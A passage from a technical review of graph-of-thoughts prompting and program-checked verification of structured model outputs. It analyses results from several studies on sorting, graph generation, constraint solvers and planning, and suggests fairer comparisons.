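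One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, in which the model must find a path across a five-by-five grid without stepping into a hole. In their worked example, all three starting paths went through holes. Two of them went through the same pair of holes, but only one of the two evaluations identified a hole. The path whose evaluation missed the holes had a confidence of 0.60, compared with 0.17 and 0.08 for the other two. The mistake did little harm because the next layer received the warnings from all three nodes and avoided the holes listed in them.

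False warnings spread in the same way. The second layer of nodes wrongly labelled a safe square as a hole. In a sorting example, the model wrongly reported that 1496 appeared twice in the input, and later nodes received this claim too. The answer prompt describes such hints as possibly wrong and instructs the model to check them against the input. Shin and Kim report that misinformation gradually disappears over the layers.

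The confidence *c* of a node combines the score with the probability of the score's token:

*c* = *s* × Pr(*s*)^(1/*e*)

Here *s* is the score divided by 100, Pr(*s*) is the probability the model assigned to writing that score, and *e* is presumably the constant 2.718. For a score of 80 to which the model assigned a probability of 0.6, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.6^0.37, or about 0.66.

Pr(*s*) measures how concentrated the model's probability is on one particular number, not how likely the answer is to be right. The formula therefore oddly lowers the confidence when the probability is spread over similar scores. If a model divides its probability evenly among 80, 85 and 90, its confidence drops to between 0.53 and 0.60, depending on which number it writes. Uncertainty over a low score also makes the confidence even lower.

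The program uses the confidence to set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, for the next nodes. The temperature starts near 0.7 and moves towards a minimum, *t*_min:

*t* = *t*_min + ½ (0.7 − *t*_min)(1 + cos(π *N_c* / *N_t*)), with *t*_min = 1 − √(1 − (1 − *c*)²)

*N_c* is the number of nodes processed so far and *N_t* is the total. (The printed formula omits π, but the temperatures in the worked example match the formula only if π is included.) By the end of the run, a confidence of 0.64 gives a temperature of 0.07, and a confidence of 0.18 gives 0.43. The model's answers therefore stay varied where it gave a poor score and become mostly repetitive where it gave a good one. A wrong answer with a high score would also make later answers less varied.

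The model has to state the score before its reasons. When Shin and Kim reversed the order, the model often gave 0 or 100 with a probability close to 1, whether or not the answer was correct. Asking for the score first produced more varied scores. The program also repeats the request if the probability of the score is below a minimum, which in the sorting tests was 0.99 for scores of 0 and 100 and 0.5 for all others.

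More varied scores aren't necessarily more accurate, and a score given before the check can't reflect what the check finds. Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8×22B consistently gave a score of 100 even when the score came first. The enhanced graph still did better with these two models than a chain, a tree or the 2023 graph, so its advantage can't depend much on informative scores.

A variant that fixes the temperature at 1 removes the score's main use but keeps the written criticism, and its results support the same conclusion. With GPT-4o mini, this variant's sorting accuracy was 91.7% on 128 numbers and 87.9% on 256, compared with 92.1% and 88.3% for the full method. On Frozen Lake, the full method did better in three of four comparisons and slightly worse in the fourth.

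The three steps make each answer about three times as expensive, so Shin and Kim used fewer nodes to keep the total cost close to that of the 2023 graph. Sorting 128 numbers cost an average of 3.8 cents with the enhanced graph and 3.2 cents with the 2023 graph. For 256 numbers, the costs were 4.3 and 5.3 cents. The enhanced graph's cost rises more slowly because most of its output is explanation, which grows less than the list does.

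### Running the 2023 method with a median candidate

Shin and Kim also ran the 2023 method themselves, but their version keeps the candidate with the median score, while the original program keeps the one with the best score. They argue that solving a problem with the help of the evaluation metric isn't an advantage of the graph's structure, and they use the median to stand in for a random choice.

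The printed 32-digit sorting run shows how much this change can matter. Ten attempts to repair a list with one error produced lists with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8 and 10 errors. Keeping the best gives a perfect list, while keeping a median attempt gives a list with four or five errors, which is worse than before the repair. Taking the median still differs slightly from choosing at random, because it requires a checker and avoids the worst attempts.

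For merging contracts, Shin and Kim used the data and scoring prompt from 2023. The scores, as percentages, were very close together:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Single chain | 77.8 |
| Tree | 76.7 |
| Graph of thoughts, median | 76.4 |
| Enhanced graph | 76.0 |
| Direct prompt | 76.0 |
| Enhanced graph, fixed temperature | 75.0 |

All six scored within three points of each other, and the single chain came first. Shin and Kim conclude that the model's ratings are too crude to show the known advantages of chains and trees. That may be right, given how much the ratings varied in the 2023 run, but the methods may also be about equally good at this task. Telling these explanations apart would require another measure of quality, such as a list of clauses that the merged contract must contain.

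The sorting test used whole numbers up to 1,000 or 1,500 instead of digits. Accuracy here is the count of numbers found in both the output and the correct list, divided by the count found in either. At 84% accuracy on 256 numbers, about 40 could be missing, so none of these methods was close to reliable.

| Model | Numbers | Lists | Chain | Tree | Graph, median | Enhanced graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
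| GPT-4o mini | 128 | 100 | 90.4 | 92.3 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 256 | 100 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 256 | 10 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 95.9 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 256 | 10 | 82.9 | 71.9 | 83.9 | 89.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 256 | 10 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 94.4 | 95.0 |

Tree-of-thoughts prompting won twice, with GPT-4o mini on 128 numbers and with Claude 3 Haiku on 256. The first win is small, and the second is based on ten lists. The tree also differs from the one in the 2023 tests because it adds the previous incorrect answer to the prompt instead of scoring and exploring each element. Shin and Kim do not say how it recognises an answer as incorrect.

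The most informative results may be those for the two kinds of chain tried with GPT-4o mini. One chain, whose results are in the table, copied out the input before sorting it. On 256 numbers it scored 83.2% in a single reply, compared with 70.7% for a direct prompt and 84.4% for the graph. The enhanced graph's answer prompt also begins by copying the input, which may explain part of its lead over the 2023 graph.

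The other chain split the list into four parts, sorted each part and merged them, all in one reply. It scored 72.1% on 128 numbers and 49.5% on 256, well below a direct prompt. The model lost many numbers while splitting the list and sometimes returned only the first part instead of merging all four. The graph, which splits the list across separate calls, did much better, but it also had several candidates to choose from, so the separate calls may not be the only reason.

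On Frozen Lake, GPT-4o found a valid path in 59% of attempts with the enhanced graph, about 51% with a chain and between 40% and 44% with a tree. Shin and Kim left out the 2023 graph because the task can't be split into parts.

### Splitting the task or scoring the parts

These results may mean that splitting a long input helps whether or not the scorer is good. With the median rule, the graph still beat the tree on 256 numbers, by 9 points for GPT-4o mini and 12 for Mixtral. Its lead over a direct prompt grew from less than one point on 128 numbers to almost 14 on 256. In the 2023 results, the graph's lead over the deep tree also grew with the length of the list.

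Another interpretation is that much of the original advantage came from reliable scoring. On 128 digits in 2023, the graph had 62% fewer errors than the wide tree. In Shin and Kim's median test on 128 numbers, it had 9% more errors than the tree (11.9 versus 10.9). But Shin and Kim also changed the model, the numbers and the kind of tree, so the lost advantage can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone.

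The scorer alone can't explain the 2023 results either, because the trees also selected their candidates by score. On lists of 64 digits, the graph's median error was 61% below the deep tree's and 65% below the chain's. The deep tree, which made many scored attempts at the whole list, therefore had a median error only about 10% below that of the chain, which made one unscored attempt.

The two readings are compatible if a scorer is most useful when the parts are small. Suppose a list has four parts, and a model that sorts the whole list gets each part right 20% of the time, independently of the others. The table gives the chance of a fully correct list after 20 sorting attempts, assuming a program merges the parts without error.

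| Set-up | Random choice | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts at the whole list | 0.2% | 3% |
| 5 attempts at each part, parts no easier | 0.2% | 20% |
| 5 attempts at each part, each right 50% of the time | 6% | 88% |

In the second row, splitting helps only because the checker can choose a good version of each part separately. In the third row, each part is also easier because its prompt is shorter, as Riesen and von Niederhäusern's measurements suggest it should be, so splitting helps even when the version of each part is chosen at random. Most of the improvement still requires the checker.

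An experiment could separate these effects by testing whole lists and separate parts with three ways of choosing among candidates: at random, by the model's own scores and by an exact checker. All six combinations should use the same model, lists and total budget. If splitting helps by itself, the separate parts will give better results than the whole lists even when candidates are chosen at random. If reliable scoring is the main cause, the gap will be small with random choice and large with the checker. The runs with the model's own scores would show how much of that gap remains when no checker is available.

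The choice should be random instead of a median, and an extra run should merge the parts with ordinary code to rule out merging errors. All methods should also copy the input first, because that helped the chain so much. The share of fully correct lists would be a more useful measure than average accuracy, because a list with 40 missing numbers is of little use even if 84% of it is right.

These tests also need a different task if the model can run code. A few lines of Python can sort a list or intersect two sets exactly, and a text search can count country names from a given list. With these tools, even a direct prompt should solve all three tasks at almost any length, and the graph would have nothing to improve. Merging contracts would still be a useful test, but the 2023 experiments had no independent scorer for it.

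## Whether verification makes structured outputs more reliable

Merged contracts are hard to evaluate because nobody has written down exactly what a good merge must satisfy. Many other outputs, such as flowcharts, delivery plans and data records, have explicit rules. A program can often check whether an output follows these rules without knowing the right answer, but an output that follows them can still be wrong.

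### Format, constraints and content

Suppose a British customer writes to a travel agency, "Two of us, out on 3/5/2027 and back on 10/5/2027." A model turns the message into this record:

```
{"outbound": "2027-03-05", "return": "2027-10-05", "passengers": 2}
```

The record is valid JSON and has every field. It also satisfies the agency's rules, because the return is later than the outbound flight and there is at least one passenger. But the customer meant 3 May and 10 May, and the record lists flights on 5 March and 5 October.

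A program that receives only the record can't detect this error. The agency could catch this record by limiting trips to 60 days. But the same misreading turns a trip from 3 to 4 May into one from 5 March to 5 April, which would still pass.

The same three levels apply to other outputs:

| Output | Valid format | Satisfied constraints | Correct content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data record | The JSON is readable | The return is after the outbound flight | The dates are the ones the customer meant |
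| Flowchart | Software can draw it | It has one start, and every step is reachable | The steps match the written description |
| Code | The program is readable | It runs without an error | It gives the right answer |
| Delivery plan | The schedule is readable | No vehicle is overloaded | The orders and travel times are real |

### Checking graphs against their instructions

Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphInstruct*, tested how well models generate graphs that follow instructions. Each graph is the model's output, a list of nodes and edges, not a graph of thoughts. The benchmark has 800 instructions at six levels. Eleven models answered every instruction five times with each of four prompts, and a twelfth did so with only one prompt, producing about 180,000 graphs in total.

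| Level | Instructions | Example | Gap between strongest and weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 100 | A graph with 3 nodes | 0.057 |
| One constraint | 200 | A tree with 5 nodes | 0.120 |
| Several constraints | 200 | A connected graph with 8 nodes and 3 edges at each | 0.219 |
| Numerical properties | 150 | A graph with 12 nodes and a limit on its density | 0.073 |
| Subject matter | 100 | A social network with 10 users | 0.122 |
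| Editing | 50 | Add as few edges as possible so that every node has 3 | 0.106 |

The gaps are differences in a quality score that ranges from 0 to 1. At every level, a program's check that the instruction was followed makes up at least 62% of the score, and the rest measures structure, wording and similarity to reference graphs. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the graphs were right.

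The strongest and weakest models differed most on instructions with several constraints, which makes sense because each constraint is another chance to fail. For example, when told to produce a three-by-five grid of nodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied all seven constraints, while GPT-4o mini wrote 19 nodes instead of 15 and broke four constraints.

Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed effects. Wei and colleagues tried a bare instruction to think step by step and three worked examples with reasoning. On average, the examples raised the score by 0.045 for editing and 0.049 for subject matter, but lowered it by 0.048 for numerical properties. They helped all three Qwen3.5 models, hurt GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and made almost no difference to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The bare instruction carried less risk of lowering the score, with average changes between −0.007 and +0.038 depending on the level.

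They suggest that differences in training data explain why the model families respond differently. For the weaker GPT models, a simpler explanation covers much of the effect, which is that the examples led to graphs the program couldn't read. These are GPT-4o mini's results on instructions with several constraints:

| Prompt | Score | Unreadable graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 0.726 | 34% |
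| Plain | 0.585 | 45% |
| Examples without reasoning | 0.427 | 56% |
| Examples with reasoning | 0.451 | 62% |

Reasoning helped when used without examples, and examples did harm even without reasoning, so the reasoning was probably not the problem here. Much of the change seems to come from format, as with some of the apparent self-correction described earlier.

### Retries and feedback

Three of the models were also used to test ways of improving the graphs. The table gives their scores across all six levels, with Qwen3.5-35B's thinking mode off.

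| Method | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.752 | 0.822 | 0.809 |
| Three attempts without feedback | 0.749 | 0.827 | 0.800 |
| Self-consistency | 0.751 | 0.820 | 0.804 |
| Best of the four prompts at each level | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.872 |
| Feedback from a program checker | 0.820 | 0.874 | 0.883 |
| Feedback, chosen prompts and domain hints | 0.855 | 0.894 | 0.907 |

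Neither retries nor self-consistency changed the score by more than 0.01. Wei and colleagues call this a strong null result, but the retries were unlikely to change the score because the program kept the last of three attempts without checking any of them, and a third attempt is on average no better than a first. Self-consistency has the problem described earlier, that correct answers may not match. Neither test shows what would happen if a checker picked the best of three fresh attempts.

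That missing comparison makes the gain from feedback harder to interpret. In the feedback runs, the program checked each graph against the instruction, put the result in a new prompt and requested a revision. It kept the revision only if the new graph satisfied a larger share of the constraints. The checker therefore selected graphs as well as supplying feedback.

With GPT-4o mini and three rounds, the score depended on how much detail the feedback contained:

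| Feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| None, and no checking | 0.749 |
| Some constraint failed | 0.795 |
| The kind of constraint that failed | 0.802 |
| The expected and actual values | 0.810 |

Of the 0.061 gain, 0.046 (75%) came with plain pass/fail feedback, the least informative kind. This weakens the case for Wei and colleagues' conclusion that richer feedback matters more than extra rounds. Some of the gain may also be due to selection alone, because the program still compared versions by the share of constraints they satisfied. Similarly, Stechly and colleagues found that repeated attempts with a checker did as well as detailed feedback on graph colouring.

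More rounds of feedback soon stopped helping. GPT-4o mini scored 0.800 with one round of detailed feedback, 0.821 with five and 0.816 with twenty. The first round produced about 70% of the improvement seen after five.

Feedback also beat the best prompt for each level by only 0.011 to 0.017. This comparison favours the prompts, because the researchers chose them after seeing the results. The full combination led by more, 0.035 to 0.050, but its rules for choosing prompts also came from results on the same 800 instructions.

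### Where more rounds did not help

At the subject-matter level, GPT-4o mini scored between 0.750 and 0.754 in all 24 combinations of rounds and feedback. The graphs already followed most of the instructions, with average instruction scores between 0.89 and 0.93 across the models. They scored poorly on textual similarity to the reference graphs, averaging 0.05, which accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall from a perfect score under the published weights.

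One printed instruction for a social network specifies the number of nodes, the density, the minimum number of edges at each node, whether the graph is connected and whether the edges have a direction. A graph of ten nodes numbered 0 to 9 could meet all of these constraints without representing any social relationships. The checker had no rule for whether the graph represented a social network, so its feedback couldn't mention this problem.

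Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the score at this level for all eleven models, by 0.069 on average. Wei and colleagues conclude that models need relevant examples here instead of more rounds. That is a reasonable reading, but part of the ceiling comes from the measure, because a good social network may look nothing like the reference.

GraphInstruct did not test graph-of-thoughts prompting. None of its runs split an instruction into parts, solved them separately and merged the results, and its main survey left out reasoning models. Its results are therefore relevant to two components of the method, multiple attempts and scoring, but can't show whether the whole method works.

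### One round of feedback on harder tasks

*Are LLMs Truly Graph-Savvy?* (Demirci, Kerur and Singh, 2025) tested fifteen models, including reasoning models, on five tasks: a delivery schedule, a social network, a quantum circuit, a network of genes and diseases, and a road network. It used a stricter measure, the share of outputs that satisfied every constraint. If a model's first answer failed, the model received the checker's report and tried once more.

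The gain varied widely between models. Pass rates rose by 48 percentage points for Grok 3, about 30 for the largest Llama model (405 billion parameters), 16 to 28 for the reasoning models, and less than 5 for the two smallest Llama models. Each rate is based on only 25 outputs, so a single output changes it by 4 points.

A second attempt can raise the pass rate even if the model ignores the report. If a model passes with probability *p*, and only failed answers get another independent attempt, the pass rate rises by *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 percentage points, at *p* = 0.5. Extra attempts alone could therefore explain most of the gains for the reasoning models, but not Grok 3's. A run in which the model received only "try again" would have separated the effect of the report from the effect of the extra attempt.

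In another version of the test, the first prompt contained the checker's code so the model could check its own answer. This didn't consistently beat feedback and was sometimes worse than the task description alone, although Demirci and colleagues had expected it to help. The result suggests that running the checker as a program is more useful than having the model read its code.

The social-network task also had a deliberate gap in its rules, which defined categories of users by trust score but left out scores from 50 to 70. Models tended to invent a category for these users, and the weaker ones often kept doing so after feedback. Real specifications have gaps too, and a checker enforces only the cases its author thought of.

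### Merging drafts with a constraint solver

A checker can reject a draft, but it can't combine the good parts of several. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*, do this without asking the model to merge anything. Their method, AbsCon, has three steps:

1. The model writes ten drafts of the same graph from a written description.
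2. A program matches nodes with similar labels and positions across the drafts, then combines all the drafts into one partial model. Each node and edge gets a probability, which is the share of drafts that contain it.
3. A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best solution within given rules, decides which nodes and edges to keep.

The solver maximises Σ [*x* log *P* + (1 − *x*) log(1 − *P*)], where *P* is an element's probability and *x* is 1 if the solver keeps the element and 0 if it drops it. This is the same as choosing, from the selections the rules allow, the one with the largest product of *P* for every kept element and 1 − *P* for every dropped element.

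Suppose ten drafts describe how a company approves a contract, and seven of them include the step "archive". Four of these have an arrow to it from "sign", and three have one from "approve". One rule is that every step must be reachable from the start. The three factors in the table are for the "archive" step, the arrow from "sign" and the arrow from "approve".

| Choice | Product | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
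| Keep "archive" with no arrow | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294 | no |
| Keep it after "sign" | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.196 | yes |
| Keep it after "approve" | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.126 | yes |
| Keep both arrows | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.084 | yes |
| Leave "archive" out | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126 | yes |

The solver puts "archive" after "sign". A majority vote on the arrows would drop "archive", because each of its two possible arrows appears in fewer than half of the drafts.

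Chen and colleagues tested the method on flowcharts, taxonomies (trees of general and specific terms) and small programs that answer questions about a scene. The table gives the results for GPT-4o in percent. The content column gives the overlap with a reference graph (an F1 score) for flowcharts and taxonomies, and the share of correct answers for programs. For programs, the constraints column gives the share that ran without an error.

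| Output | Method | Constraints satisfied | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowcharts | One draft | 96.6 | 79.1 |
| Flowcharts | Majority vote | 71.5 | 78.2 |
| Flowcharts | Solver | 99.1 | 79.7 |
| Taxonomies | One draft | 83.0 | 69.7 |
| Taxonomies | Majority vote | 75.0 | 64.0 |
| Taxonomies | Solver | 99.0 | 75.9 |
| Programs | One draft | 71.3 | 65.3 |
| Programs | Majority vote | 77.3 | 51.7 |
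| Programs | Solver | 100 | 81.3 |

The solver almost guarantees that the constraints hold, but it guarantees much less about the content. Every program ran, but almost one in five gave a wrong answer. The content score for flowcharts hardly changed, partly because most single drafts already satisfied the constraints.

How well meeting the constraints predicts the quality of the content depends on the task and the model. Chen and colleagues found that drafts that satisfied all the constraints were clearly better than drafts that didn't for taxonomies with every model, and for flowcharts with three of the four models. GPT-4o's flowcharts showed no such advantage, so keeping only the drafts that passed the check would not have improved accuracy.

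For the programs, most of the gain came from checking and voting, and merging added little. A simpler method discards drafts that fail to run and takes a majority vote on the answers of the rest. It reached 80.3% with GPT-4o, compared with 65.3% for one draft and 81.3% for the solver. Across the four models, it achieved 86% to 95% of the solver's improvement. This comparison is possible only when an output can be run.

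The solver also can't add anything that all ten drafts omit. Adding drafts stopped helping after about five to eight, and it slightly worsened the smallest model's results on taxonomies and programs. Chen and colleagues suspect that small models repeat the same mistakes as they write more drafts.

When no combination of the proposed elements satisfies the rules, the solver reports that there is no solution. This is useful because some instructions are impossible to satisfy, including nine in GraphInstruct. One of them asks for a graph with a group of three nodes and a group of seven, where every node has five edges and edges run only between the groups. The first group would need 15 edges and the second 35. A model revising its answer in response to feedback could keep trying such a task until it reached its limit. A solver given only the rules could prove that the task has no solution, but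 AbsCon's solver can only rule out combinations of what the model proposed.

### Plans with parallel steps

A plan can contain steps that happen at the same time. Suppose making dough takes 20 minutes, rolling it out takes 5, heating the oven takes 15 and baking takes 30. The oven can heat while someone makes the dough, so the whole job takes 55 minutes instead of 70. If the steps form a graph, the shortest possible time is the length of its longest path.

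*Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (Lin, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) put such a graph into the prompt. It tested models on about 1,600 everyday plans and scored whether they gave the correct shortest time. With worked examples and a chain of thought, GPT-4 was right for 65.7% of the plans. Supplying the graph raised this to 73.0%, and having the model write the graph itself raised it to 77.7%. For GPT-3.5, the best result rose from 24.8% to 35.5%. Accuracy still fell sharply as plans grew.

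This result is older and uses a different method from a graph of thoughts. The graph describes the task, not the model's reasoning, and the model does everything in one reply. The score also covers only the total time, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model could write a usable schedule.

A short program can compute the longest path exactly, so the model only has to work out which steps depend on which, but a wrong dependency could still give the wrong time. Against dependencies that people had marked, GPT-4 had F1 scores of 86 and 90 on two sets of plans, compared with 89 for human annotators on both.

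The delivery task in Demirci and colleagues' study did require a schedule, and it was the hardest of the five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 49 errors per answer when given only the task description. Most came from delivery sequences that were impossible in the time available, which then broke the rules on vehicle capacity and storage. Because one wrong time can cause many reported errors, a program that repaired each error separately would waste most of its calls. Tracing the errors back to the first wrong delivery, as in the repair procedure described earlier, should work better.

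### Compared with one call to a reasoning model

A developer choosing a method today needs to know whether a graph of thoughts beats a single call to a reasoning model that costs the same. There appears to be no test of this from 2025 or 2026 for plans, code, documents or schemas, although an obscure one may exist.

Riesen and von Niederhäusern compared their automatically built graphs with single prompts, using a simulation of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They argue that newer models would succeed on larger inputs but offer no more insight. That may be true of how their controller learns, but the input size a model can handle matters a great deal to a developer. If a model can already handle each of a company's lists in one reply, splitting the lists only adds cost.

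Indirect evidence suggests that reasoning models are strong competitors. In Demirci and colleagues' tests, the four reasoning models had average pass rates of 48% to 83% across the three kinds of prompt, compared with an average of 34% for all fifteen models. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025.

An appendix to GraphInstruct also includes results that appear to come from Qwen3.5-35B with its thinking mode on. Together with the earlier results, they allow a rough comparison:

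| Qwen3.5-35B | No feedback | Checker feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 0.809 | 0.883 |
| Thinking on | 0.874 | 0.896 |

Thinking alone added 0.065, feedback alone added 0.074, and both together added only 0.087. The two methods therefore seem to fix many of the same errors, and feedback helps less when the model already reasons at length. These results come from one model on one benchmark, and the feedback runs may have used different numbers of rounds.

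The recorded token counts don't show which option uses fewer tokens overall. With GPT-4o mini, three attempts without feedback supposedly used 441 tokens per valid graph, compared with 436 for one attempt. The count seems to leave out the discarded attempts, which account for a large part of the tokens a graph of thoughts uses.

Setting equal token limits wouldn't ensure equal token use either. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families, partly because the models didn't use all the tokens they were allowed. At a medium setting, they used between 7% and 20% of their limit on average.

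A fair test would count all the tokens each method uses, including those for discarded candidates and scoring. If the graph uses as many tokens as eight calls to the reasoning model, the test should compare it with eight separate calls and have the same scorer choose the best answer. Otherwise the graph might do better only because it had a scorer and the single call didn't.
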